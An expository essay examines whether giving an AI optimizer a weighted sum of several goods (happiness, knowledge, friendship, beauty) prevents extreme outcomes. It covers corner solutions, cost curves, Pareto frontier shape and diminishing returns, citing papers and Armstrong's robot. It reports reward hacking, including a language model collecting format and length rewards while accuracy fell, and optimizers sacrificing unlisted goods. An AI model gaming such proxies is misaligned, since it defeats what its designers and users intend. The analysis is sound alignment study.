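# Why a weighted sum of several goods may not stop extreme optimization, and whether other ways of combining them do

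## Why people propose giving an optimizer several goods

To direct a powerful artificial agent, a designer could list things worth having for their own sake, such as happiness, knowledge, friendship and beauty, weight each by how much it matters, and set the agent to maximize the weighted sum. This proposal responds to an older worry in AI safety, that an agent maximizing a single good would sacrifice everything else to it. Critics answer that the worry remains, because the agent may still pour its resources into whichever good adds the most weighted value per unit of resources. Whether they are right depends on how the goods combine.

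### Optimizers and objectives

An optimizer is a system that searches for the action or state that scores highest on a given objective. The objective is a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world the system could bring about, with higher numbers being better. An optimizer does not need a mind; a route planner that looks for the quickest way home is an optimizer, and its objective is the negative of the driving time.

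Much of the worry depends on how powerful the optimizer is. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, represent power by a number k. At k = 0, every state keeps its original probability. As k rises, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability is concentrated on states that score at or near the maximum. One such optimizer multiplies each state's original probability by e^(k × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

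Their example of a railway junction shows the effect of k. An agent controls two switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train or the other turns), and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent's scores match these values except that it gives the crash 1.0. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula gives the crash a probability of 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. The same error in the objective hardly affects a weak optimizer but leads a strong one to cause the crash almost every time.

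Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar general conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe if the optimizer is capable enough, although simple or random behavior is safe under the same conditions. They add that constraining capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes.

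### The trouble with pleasure alone

Suppose an agent's only objective is happiness. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no primitive term for happiness, so the programmer must define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. The agent will pursue whatever meets that definition.

Even if the definition captures pleasure accurately, the outcome still looks bad to most people. Bostrom imagines an AI with hedonism as its final goal that fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasurable experience as possible. To save resources, it builds digital minds without any faculty that pleasure does not need, perhaps including memory, sensory perception and language. It may also replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or have many minds share most of their machinery.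 The objective gives no points for memory or language, so dropping them frees resources for more pleasure without lowering the score. The same reasoning applies to living people, whose brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

A committed hedonist could accept this result, but many philosophers would not. Their best-known reason is Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, without your knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and not merely feel as if they had. (The same entry warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly on the basis of this one case.) The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He recalls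 a futurist predicting that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. He writes that he values art, science, love, freedom and friendship, and that none of these reduces to the happiness it brings.

### Plural values and lists of goods

Philosophers call this position value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values that do not reduce to one another or to a single "supervalue". Monists hold that there is only one value. If that value is pleasure, they must treat friendship and knowledge as mere means to it. Monism is simpler, while pluralists must explain how different values compare, and many of them doubt that this can be done by adding them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) observes that people do not experience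 moral choices as simple additive puzzles. It cites Ruth Chang's suggestion that adding pleasure to a life and changing nothing else might not improve that life, because the extra pleasure upsets its balance.

Objective-list theories apply a similar thought to well-being, or what is good for a person. They name several things that make a life go better, beyond pleasant experience and the satisfaction of desires. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He makes no claim about their relative importance, and he leaves open whether some amount of any one of them is enough for a good life or whether certain items are necessary however much a person has of the others. So anyone who turns a list like Fletcher's into a weighted-sum objective has to choose the weights and also decide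 to add the goods together.

### A future that has lost only novelty

In AI safety, the usual argument for a long list of goods is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine a mind with almost all human values except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find a single highly optimized experience and replay it forever.

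Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system would not necessarily tire of repeating the same thing, because the human taste for novelty for its own sake is a particular product of evolution. In his view, most possible optimizers would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best option found so far. They would not keep seeking novelty unless something in the objective rewarded it. Novelty is also hard to reward. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky remarks that playing one level of a video game forever remains the same activity even if the pixels change color slightly each time.

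Yudkowsky gives two similar cases. In one, a mind pursues the feelings people enjoy most but has no idea that those feelings should be about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the other, an optimizer makes real discoveries but places no value on subjective experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky does not quite know whether the second case is possible. He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss, on its own, would leave the future worthless.

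People have challenged that strong claim. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *An even deeper atheism*, takes the broad lesson to be that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong objective tends to end somewhere valueless, but he says the supporting arguments are not airtight. He relays Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific sorts of "slightly wrong". He also notes that a fair number of people, including some of his friends, endorse futures of repeated bliss or of life inside experience machines. One can reject the claim that all value would vanish and still accept the more modest point that a strong optimizer will give up anything its objective leaves out whenever doing so helps the score. That point gives a designer a reason to include more goods in the objective.

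People also hope that the goods on a longer list will check one another. An agent scored on pleasure alone loses nothing by stripping its digital minds of memory and language. If knowledge and friendship also score points, the agent loses points on both, since minds without memory know little and make poor friends. With enough goods on the list, they expect every ugly shortcut to lower the score on at least one of them, so that the agent has to settle on a mixture that resembles a good life.

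### Writing the hope as a formula

The simplest way to put several goods into one objective is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here n is the number of goods on the list. Each x is the amount of one good, so x₁ might be units of happiness and x₂ units of knowledge. Each w is that good's weight, the value of one more unit of it. V is the total score. Because the weights are fixed, the millionth unit of happiness adds as much to V as the first, however much knowledge there is. A surplus of one good can therefore always make up for a shortfall in another, which is known as compensation. If happiness has weight 3 and knowledge has weight 2, two extra units of happiness exactly offset the loss of three units of knowledge.

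What the optimizer can do with such a formula depends on the feasible set, which contains every combination of goods that the available resources and technology allow. For example, an agent might have 100 hours, each of which can produce one unit of either happiness or knowledge. The dots, letters and slashes below mark combinations this agent can reach.

```
knowledge
100 |B
 75 |......\
 50 |............M
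 25 |..................\
  0 |........................A
     0     25    50    75    100   happiness
```

The sloping edge from B to A is the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations in which no good can increase without another decreasing. Below the edge the agent is wasting hours. On it, more happiness means less knowledge. With weights of 3 and 2, the even mixture at M scores 250, all knowledge at B scores 200, and all happiness at A scores 300. The optimizer goes to A. This is a corner solution, an optimum in which one good, or very few, gets all the resources and the rest get the minimum. (The general rule compares how much value each good yields per unit of resources.)

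Frontiers can also be curved. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that runs a restaurant on a budget and whose designers have trained it to care about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients please the customers but mean fewer meals. Because the agent's score rises with both goods, enough optimizing power is sure to bring it to the frontier, but not to any particular part of it. Cross and colleagues show that for every point on the frontier, some scoring function increases with both goods and has its maximum there. This includes the far end, where the agent sacrifices satisfaction entirely to the number of meals. They don't show how likely training is to produce such a function, but their result means that putting both goods into the objective is not enough to guarantee a compromise between them.

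### Three complaints

People who distrust the weighted sum often say it "goes to an extreme", by which they may mean any of three faults.

One is concentration, where the optimizer spends everything on a single good, as it did at A. This resulted from adding amounts at fixed weights, together with the shape of the feasible set. The measurements were correct, and the designer may have intended exactly those weights.

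Another is gaming, which means raising a good's measure without raising the good. The amounts in the formula come from sources such as a questionnaire, a sensor, or a trained model that rates what it sees. Each is a proxy for what people value, and a strong optimizer may find ways to raise the proxy alone. AI researchers call the wider phenomenon reward hacking, where optimizing a misspecified objective produces results nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues note that most examples in the earlier literature are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Gaming can occur without a corner, since an agent could divide its hours evenly between happiness and knowledge and fake both.

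The remaining complaint is that the designer chose the wrong goods or the wrong weights. Yudkowsky's future without novelty is a case of a missing good. The weights can be wrong even when the list is complete and every measure is accurate. If people's values are 2a + b and the agent's objective is a + 2b, the agent will tend to favor states rich in b where people would prefer a.

Keeping these faults apart matters because the usual remedy is to change the aggregation rule, the formula that turns the amounts of several goods into one score. A weighted sum is one such rule. A designer can instead give each good diminishing returns, so that every further unit adds less value than the one before (a concave value function). The function can also saturate, so that the good's contribution levels off and never passes a ceiling. Or the rule can reward goods only when they are present together. Economists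 compare many of these rules by their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily spending moves to a good that becomes cheaper. It is infinite for a weighted sum and zero when goods count only in fixed proportions.

Rules of this kind control how the optimizer divides its resources, so they most directly address concentration. They may do much less about the other two complaints. A rule that makes the optimizer devote some resources to each listed good will not protect friendship if the optimizer can fake the friendship score or if friendship is not on the list.

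## Working out where a weighted sum sends the optimizer

The agent with 100 hours chose happiness over knowledge because an hour produced one unit of either, so only the weights differed. Most goods also differ in how much time or other resources a unit takes to produce, so the weights alone are a poor guide to where the optimizer will go.

### Value per unit of budget

Suppose that each unit of a good costs the same however many units the optimizer makes. Write c for that cost, w for the good's weight and s for the amount the optimizer spends on it. Spending s yields s/c units, which add w × s/c to the score, so the total is

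V = (w₁/c₁)s₁ + (w₂/c₂)s₂ + ... + (wₙ/cₙ)sₙ

A good's ratio w/c is the value gained by spending one unit of budget on it. If the optimizer is spending anything on a good with a lower ratio than another's, it can move one unit of budget to the better good and gain the difference between the ratios. Each further unit moved gains the same amount, because the ratios don't change as spending shifts. The optimizer therefore keeps moving budget until all of it goes to the good with the highest weight divided by cost.

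Here are four goods and a budget of 100:

| Good | Weight | Cost per unit | Weight ÷ cost | Score if it gets the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Friendship | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Beauty | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 200 |

Beauty has the smallest weight and takes everything, 200 units for a score of 200. Spending 25 on each good would score 107.5. The designer gave happiness four times the weight of beauty, but happiness costs ten times as much, so the optimizer makes none of it. (Whether the designer should object to that result is a separate matter.)

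Adding a fifth good, say play, does little to restrain this. If play has weight 2 and costs 1.25, its ratio of 1.6 is the second best on the list, but play still gets nothing. If play has weight 5 and costs 2, its ratio is 2.5, so the entire budget moves to play and the 200 units of beauty disappear. With constant costs, a new good either changes nothing or replaces the old winner, so lengthening the list doesn't make the goods limit one another.

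The switch is also abrupt. If the cost of play stays at 2, play gets none of the budget at a weight of 3.9 and all of it at 4.1. At exactly 4 its ratio equals beauty's, and every way of dividing the budget between the two scores 200. The best attainable score rises only from 200 to 205 across this range, so someone watching the score would hardly notice that the world had changed completely. A designer who knows the right weight only to within 5% cannot say which of the two worlds to expect. A switch can also happen without any change to the objective. If beauty's cost rose from 0.5 to just over 1, the budget would go to knowledge.

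Something similar can happen when developers train a language model on several rewards at once. The difficulty of earning each reward then corresponds to its cost. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which a fixed weighted sum steered the model toward rewards that were easier to earn or came more often. In one case, the total reward rose while answer accuracy fell, because the model was collecting the rewards for format and length.

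### Several scarce resources

An optimizer may have more than one limited resource. Maximizing a weighted sum under several such limits is a linear programming problem, and a standard theorem extends the single-budget rule to this case. With m limited resources, there is always an optimum in which at most m goods are above zero.

To see why, suppose an optimum contains three goods and only two resources are limited. The optimizer has three amounts to adjust and only two totals to hold fixed, so some exchange of one good against the others leaves both totals unchanged. This exchange cannot raise the score, since the starting point was already optimal, and it cannot lower the score, since the reverse exchange would then raise it. The score therefore stays the same, and the optimizer can continue the exchange until one of the three goods reaches zero.

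In the four-good example, suppose every unit of every good also takes one hour, and the optimizer has 100 hours as well as a budget of 100. Beauty alone now scores only 100, because the hours run out with half the budget unspent. Knowledge alone also scores 100, because the budget runs out with two-thirds of the hours unused. The best plan is 20 units of knowledge and 80 of beauty, which uses up both resources and scores 140. Happiness and friendship still get nothing. Adding a second scarce resource brought a second good into the plan, but with two scarce resources the best plan would need no more than two goods even if the list had fifty.

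George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm for such problems in 1947. An early test of it was to find the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods. By the same counting argument, some cheapest diet contains nine foods or fewer. Dantzig later got extreme solutions when he tried to optimize his own diet, a story he told in a 1990 essay that Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) revisits. The first solution had him drinking vinegar by the liter. When he removed vinegar from the list and ran the program again, he got another extreme solution, based on about 200 bouillon cubes a day.

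### When costs rise with quantity

All of this assumes that every unit of a good costs the same. Suppose instead that costs rise with the square of the quantity, so that x units of a good cost c × x². A very small amount of any good is then nearly free, and each further unit costs more than the last. The optimizer still moves budget toward whichever good yields the most value for the next unit spent, but that good becomes more expensive as its quantity grows, so the optimizer stops when the next unit spent would yield the same value on every good.

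For square costs, that condition makes the spending on each good proportional to w²/c, which is 3.2 for happiness, 3 for knowledge, 1 for friendship and 2 for beauty. Happiness therefore gets about 35% of the budget, knowledge 33%, friendship 11% and beauty 22%, although the objective is the same weighted sum that earlier led to spending everything on beauty. This plan scores 30.3, while spending everything on beauty would score only 14.1. An even split scores 29.7, so the precise division hardly matters here. The scores are lower than before because large quantities now cost so much.

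It is easy to underestimate how much costs must rise. The table shows the percentage of spending on each good when x units cost c × x^p, for several values of p.

| p | Happiness | Knowledge | Friendship | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant cost) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.1 | under 0.1 | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 99.7 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 33 | 11 | 22 |

At p = 1.1 every good gets something, so the optimum is technically no longer a corner, but it is too close to one for people to notice the difference.

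*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An optimizer given this full objective would set each good at 5, for a total of 20, because putting everything into one good would give only 10. But the paper also proves that if the agent's score omits some goods and the agent settles on an optimum, the omitted goods end at their minimum.

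Training methods for language models can add a penalty that rises as the model changes. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) sets out a common form of the objective, a weighted sum of rewards minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. When the penalty grows faster the further the model departs, small moves toward each reward add little to the penalty, while a large move toward any one of them adds a lot. The trained model can then end up with some of each reward. Because this balance comes from the penalty, the trade-offs among the rewards matter more as developers weaken the penalty.

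### Economies of scale and joint production

Unit costs can also fall as quantity grows, which brings back the corner solution. Suppose two goods have equal weights, and doubling the spending on either one quadruples its output. Splitting the budget evenly produces a quarter as much of each good as the full budget would, so the mixture scores half as much as either good alone. The optimizer therefore does best by producing only one of them, whereas with constant costs and equal ratios, every split scored the same.

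Setup costs are a common source of such economies. If the optimizer in the example of four goods with square costs must also pay a fixed sum for each good it produces, it drops friendship when that sum is 10, keeps only happiness and knowledge at 20, and keeps only happiness at 40. It produces no beauty at 20 or 40, although beauty was the winner under constant costs. To predict a corner of this kind, a designer has to compare what each good would yield if it received the whole budget, since the value of the first unit can mislead.

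Joint production works in the other direction. A study group might cost 4 and yield one unit each of happiness, knowledge and friendship. Those units are worth 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the group yields 2.25 per unit of budget, more than beauty's 2. The optimizer funds 25 study groups and scores 225. It still puts everything into a single activity, as the ratio rule predicts, but that activity produces three goods. This balance is fragile. If the cost of beauty fell from 0.5 to 0.4, its ratio would rise to 2.5 and the optimizer would spend the whole budget on beauty instead.

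Joint production may help explain why aggregation rules sometimes make no difference. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained small language models on separate scores for twelve principles, including factuality, empathy and conciseness. He combined the scores in seven ways, among them a weighted sum, the lowest score and the product. He compared six of these on predicting people's preferences, and they did about equally well. When he trained one of the small models, GPT-2-medium, with the different rules, the differences in quality were indistinguishable from noise. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and a change to a response that raises several scores at once will raise the combined score under most rules. Another possible explanation is that the training did not optimize strongly enough for the rules to produce different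 results, and Williams's results don't show which explanation is right.

### The shape of the frontier

Costs affect the shape of the Pareto frontier. Constant costs and a single budget give a straight frontier, rising costs make it bulge outward, and economies of scale make it curve inward. The weighted sum gives the same score to every point along a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximizing the sum amounts to sliding this line outward, without changing its slope, as far as it can go while still touching the feasible set. The point where it touches is the optimum.

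Three example frontiers each run from 100 units of happiness and no knowledge to 100 units of knowledge and no happiness. The weights are still 3 and 2.

| Frontier | Even mixture | Score of even mixture | Where the optimizer goes | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulging outward (a quarter circle) | 71 of each | 354 | 83 happiness, 55 knowledge | 361 |
| Straight | 50 of each | 250 | 100 happiness | 300 |
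| Curving inward | 25 of each | 125 | 100 happiness | 300 |

Changing the weights moves the optimum along the outward-bulging frontier. On the inward-curving one, no weights make the optimizer choose the even mixture, 25 of each. The point with 50 of each is halfway along the straight line between the two ends, but it is out of reach on this frontier. Its score is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the better end scores at least as much. That end therefore scores higher than the point with 25 of each, whatever the weights. The same argument works for any stretch of frontier that sags below a straight line between two feasible points, so the optimizer chooses a point to one side of that stretch or the other.

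This result is well established. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why varying the weights reaches every part of the frontier only when the frontier has the right shape, and why, even then, evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced outcomes. In the four-good cost formula, if one of two equally costly goods has a weight 10% higher than the other's, it gets 55% of the spending when p = 2 and 74% when p = 1.1, where the frontier is nearly straight. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) concludes that adding up objectives is problematic for anyone who does not know the frontier's shape in advance.

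*On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) extended the point to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test game, a submarine can collect one of ten treasures. The more valuable ones lie farther away, so each treasure is a different compromise between wealth and time, and the game's frontier curves inward. Shah and Jeewa trained an agent on this game with eleven different pairs of weights (*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, 2025), and it found only the nearest treasure and the farthest. By the scores they report, the switch from the nearest to the farthest comes when treasure carries about 30% of the weight. Pareto Q-learning, a method that does not reduce the two rewards to one score, found nine of the ten. In a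 second game, whose frontier is unknown, the weighted sum found more solutions than Chebyshev scalarization, a rule that scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The weighted sum missed most of the treasures in the first game because that game's frontier curves inward.

An agent that can choose between two plans at random can achieve, on average, any outcome on the straight line between them, which fills in every sag in the frontier. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of decision problems, the achievable long-run averages form a flat-sided solid whose corners are plans without randomness. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that, with randomization allowed, every outcome on the frontier can be reached with some choice of weights. But a weighted sum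 still gives the optimizer no reason to prefer a mixture to the extremes. A mixture on a flat side scores highest only when the weights match the slope of that side exactly, and then the two ends score just as high. Even if the optimizer did toss a coin between a world of pure beauty and a world of pure knowledge, the result would be balanced only on average, since either world is an extreme.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the same geometry to argue that developers should not combine human values into one weighted sum, and it recommends strict priorities or constraints where the stakes are high. The geometry's support for that advice depends on the shape of the frontier in each case, which can surprise even specialists. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) examined designs for an L-shaped mechanical part and found that the frontier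 bends inward where the material pulls away from the sharp inner corner.

### The word "concave" and the C-MORAL claim

Researchers call these shapes "convex" or "concave", but the same word can mean opposite things. Economists call an outward-bulging frontier of what a country can produce "concave to the origin", and a weighted sum works well on it. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) uses "concave" for a frontier on which a weighted sum fails. Frommann's goals are things to minimize, such as mass and drag, so the ideal point is at the origin and his concave frontier bulges away from it. The balanced design on that frontier scores 0.562 on each of two criteria, where lower is better. With equal weights, its weighted sum is also 0.562, while the designs at either end get 0.5. All 99 pairs of weights he tried led to an endpoint.

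Checking whether a paper maximizes or minimizes doesn't help either. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) maximizes rewards and says that no linear weighting favors solutions in "concave regions" of the frontier, meaning the parts that curve inward. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) calls a shape convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and "non-convex or concave" if it does not. A reader can avoid the vocabulary by asking whether the average of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. The frontier bulges outward if the average is feasible and the optimizer can usually do better still, and it curves inward if the average is out of reach.

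*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to modify drug molecules so as to improve several properties at once. It argues that the frontier between competing properties is "typically strictly concave", that a linear objective inevitably drives the solution to a corner of such a frontier, and that this is the root cause of models sacrificing one property for another. If "concave" means bulging outward, as it often does when the goal is to maximize, the claim about corners is false, because a weighted sum can then settle on a mixture. If it means curving inward, that claim is correct. But the paper neither measures the shape of the frontier nor cites anyone who has.

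The choice of rule did matter in their experiment. An attempt succeeded if the new molecule improved every deficient property by a set margin and kept every satisfactory one within a tolerance. The starting model succeeded 33.7% of the time. Further training on the plain average of the property scores lowered that to 24.2%, and the new molecules resembled the originals much less. Training on the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, raised the success rate to 39.7%. Rescaling each property to run from 0 to 1 raised it again, to 48.9%.

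An inward-curving frontier is only one possible reason for the plain average's poor results. If some properties are easier to improve than others, the weight-per-cost rule predicts neglect of the harder ones even on a straight frontier. Units may also have contributed. The required improvement was 1.0 for a property related to how readily the molecule dissolves in fat, and only 0.1 or 0.2 for the others, so that property could dominate a plain average. Gao and colleagues did not test this directly by trying the plain average with the rescaled scores. They did run a second training method that puts the properties on a common scale in a different way, and there the plain average did even worse, at 9.5%, so units are unlikely to be the full explanation. The measure of success also favors rules that penalize a low score on any one property, because it requires every property to pass at once.

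Gao and colleagues add that with the geometric mean the optimum "naturally settles near the center" of a concave frontier. It often does, but if the frontier curves inward far enough, the geometric mean also favors the extremes. For example, if the feasible outcomes are (10, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 10), their products are 10, 9 and 10, so the optimizer won't choose (3, 3).

### The costs a very capable optimizer would face

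Whether the optimizer ends up at a corner therefore depends on how costs change at the scale on which it operates. An agent buying things in today's economy would mostly face rising costs, because it would use the best land, the most suitable workers and the cheapest materials first. If it tried to spend its whole budget on beauty, painters and marble would become expensive, and knowledge would become cheap by comparison.

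There are reasons to expect a much more capable agent to escape this. Once it has a design for something that can be copied, such as a digital mind or a factory, each new copy takes about as many resources as the last, and the resources used to develop the design are spread over all the copies. When one input runs short, the agent can look for a substitute. Even several scarce resources protect fewer goods if the agent can convert one into another at a fixed rate, because they then act as a single resource.

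A single good that is easy to copy can be enough to produce an extreme outcome. Suppose that happiness, knowledge and friendship keep their square costs and only beauty has a constant cost of 0.5. The optimizer buys each of the first three until the next unit of spending on it yields no more than the 2 that unit would yield if spent on beauty. The first three together take 0.45 of the budget of 100, and beauty takes the other 99.55. If the budget grows to 10,000, the first three still take 0.45. Rising costs keep the goods in balance only if they apply to every good on the list.

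Some goods do depend on inputs that nobody can copy. If "friendship" means friendship among the people alive today, the resources needed to produce more of it must eventually climb steeply, because those people are limited in number and have limited time. But the optimizer can create more minds if friendship among minds of any kind counts. The designer's definition of a good therefore helps determine how many resources it takes to produce more of it, whatever its weight.

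The best reason to doubt that great capability always leads to a corner is that copying can also preserve a mixture. Suppose the optimizer builds settlements, each with a fixed overhead of 10 that all four goods share, and within each settlement costs rise with the square of the quantity, as before. With a budget of 100, the best plan is five identical settlements, each spending 10 on overhead and 10 on a mixture of all four goods, for a total score of 48. Five settlements devoted to happiness alone would score 28. With ten times the budget, the optimizer builds fifty of the mixed settlements. The mixture survives even though each additional settlement costs the same, because the best settlement to copy contains all four goods.

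The outcome then depends on whether some unit that produces only one good takes fewer resources to make. Bostrom's hedonium is such a unit for pleasure. An optimizer with a longer list of goods would keep memory, language and any other faculty that added enough value to justify the resources it used. But it would search just as hard for ways to produce separately the goods that have so far come together, and it would keep a study group only as long as nothing else produced more value per unit of resources.

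A designer who applies the weight-per-cost rule using current costs may therefore predict the wrong corner. In the four-good example, happiness has a weight of 4 and a cost of 5, so it gets none of the budget. If the optimizer found a way to produce happiness at a cost below 2, it would spend the whole budget on happiness instead of beauty.

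## Judging whether a one-good outcome is a mistake

In the four-good example with constant costs, the optimizer gets the highest possible score, 200, by spending its whole budget on beauty. Suppose the list of goods, the weights and the measures are all correct, and a unit of beauty is worth half a unit of friendship however much of either already exists. Then the world of pure beauty is the best one possible within the budget, and a designer who recoils from it is mistaken. The recoil is justified only if value is not linear, so that the worth of one more unit depends on how much of that good, or of the others, already exists.

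### Armstrong's robot

AI researchers use "Goodharting" to mean optimizing a proxy so hard that it stops tracking what people care about. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that some apparent cases are not failures. His example is a robot that can stay put or move one square left or right each turn. One candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left-hand square, L, and another gives 1 for every turn on the right-hand square, R. Neither rewards the square between them. The robot gives the first function a 50.1% chance of being correct and the second 49.9%, and it can never learn more about which is correct. Its expected reward is 0.501 for each turn on L plus 0.499 for each turn on R, a weighted sum in which the probabilities are the weights, so the robot goes to L and stays there forever.

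Although it seems wrong for so small a difference to make R irrelevant, Armstrong argues that even an agent that cared only about R would have endorsed the extreme policy before anyone knew which function the robot would find more probable. If each function was equally likely to come out ahead, the robot had an even chance of spending all its time on R, so this agent could expect R to get half the turns on average. If the robot shuttled back and forth without pausing, it would be on R only one turn in four, because half its turns would go on the middle square. Longer stops would waste fewer turns, but splitting the time evenly would never bring R's share above half. An agent that cared only about L would endorse the extreme policy for the same reason, although one of the two agents will regret it later. Armstrong adds that maximizing the less probable function, or one picked at random, would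 look just as good in advance.

The agreement depends on neither side knowing that it will lose. In the four-good example, anyone who cares mainly about friendship can tell from the resources friendship requires that it will get nothing, so they have no reason to accept the policy. The robot's inability to learn also matters. The AI researcher Rohin Shah commented that if the robot could gather information about the true reward, maximizing its current best guess would almost always be worse, and Armstrong agreed.

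Armstrong then makes the returns diminish slightly. After n turns on a square, the reward for the next turn there is 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, that is 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million, so the reward falls very slowly. The robot also discounts later rewards a little. As long as neither probability is zero, the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often. The longer the robot stays on L, the closer the reward there gets to zero, while the reward on R stays what it was when the robot left, so crossing eventually becomes worthwhile.

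The robot can visit both squares infinitely often and still be close to a corner. If we ignore the turns lost in crossing, it divides its time so that the next turn has the same expected payment on either square. At 50.1% against 49.9%, it will have spent about 1,030 turns on L by the time it has spent 1,000 on R. At 60% against 40%, it will have spent about 52,000 on L.

Armstrong thinks people fear extreme outcomes because they tacitly know that their values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun seems worse to them than an ideal one. To test for this, he suggests finding two small changes that cancel out, such as slightly less friendship and slightly more fun, and making both a million times larger. If the result is much worse than the original world, your values are not linear in those goods.

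He concludes that nobody need unduly fear such outcomes if four conditions hold:

- The optimizer maximizes the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions, instead of only the likeliest one.
- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the learning process does not mark it down, for example for being complicated.
- The candidates are on a common scale, so that the optimizer does not pour its effort into whichever is easiest to push up.
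- If the ideal reward function has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them explicitly.

Armstrong expects the hardest part to be ensuring that the learning process doesn't penalize the ideal function. When some conditions fail, an option that serves several rewards at once can still help. He adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. The robot's expected reward there is 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 on L, so it chooses this compromise. But it would also choose a square with rewards of 1.5 and −0.1, where the expected reward is 0.70, even though the reward under the second function is negative.

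One commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that the exact rate of diminishing returns is difficult to infer, and that a wrong rate brings back a milder version of the same problem. Averaging over the possible rates doesn't solve this, because the slowest to diminish will probably dominate. Suppose a designer thinks a good's value is equally likely to be the natural logarithm of its amount or the square root. At 100 units, these are 4.6 and 10. At a million units, they are 14 and 1,000, so the square root makes up almost all of the average. Armstrong replied that the designer should rescale the functions so that the ones that diminish slowly don't dominate. But then the designer has to choose the amount at which the functions count equally, and choosing 100 leads to a different objective from choosing a million.

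### Balance within a life

In *The Well-Rounded Life*, Hurka (1987) asks whether a life has special value if it balances goods such as knowledge and achievement. He uses the economist's indifference graph, on which each line joins equally valuable combinations of two goods. The lines are straight for a weighted sum, but in Hurka's view they curve, because the value of a little more knowledge, compared with a little more achievement, depends on how much of each the person already has. He then allows for the practical benefits and costs of seeking balance, such as the risk that someone who takes up everything may master nothing. He concludes that the best lives for most people involve moderate specialization in one or a few goods.

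In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019), Hurka concedes that balancing has a limit. In theory, a life with immense pleasure and no knowledge or achievement could still be ideal. That hardly matters for human beings, who cannot have so much pleasure, but a powerful optimizer might be able to supply it.

Well-roundedness is also a claim about single lives. Suppose each life is better for containing a mixture of goods, and a world's value is the sum of the values of its lives. The optimizer will then look for the life that yields the most value per unit of resources and copy it, as it copied the mixed settlements, producing a world with all the goods but perhaps only one kind of life.

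### Wholes and their parts

Goods may depend on one another more closely than this. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a whole can have more or less value than the sum of the values its parts would have on their own, and he called such wholes organic unities. In a standard example, the pain of punishment is bad in itself, but on Moore's view a crime with its punishment is less bad than the crime alone. Derek Parfit later suggested that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty may have little or no value for people who take no pleasure in them, and that pleasure in many other things has no value either. If so, an optimizer could produce vast amounts of joyless knowledge in one place and mindless pleasure in another, yet create almost nothing of value.

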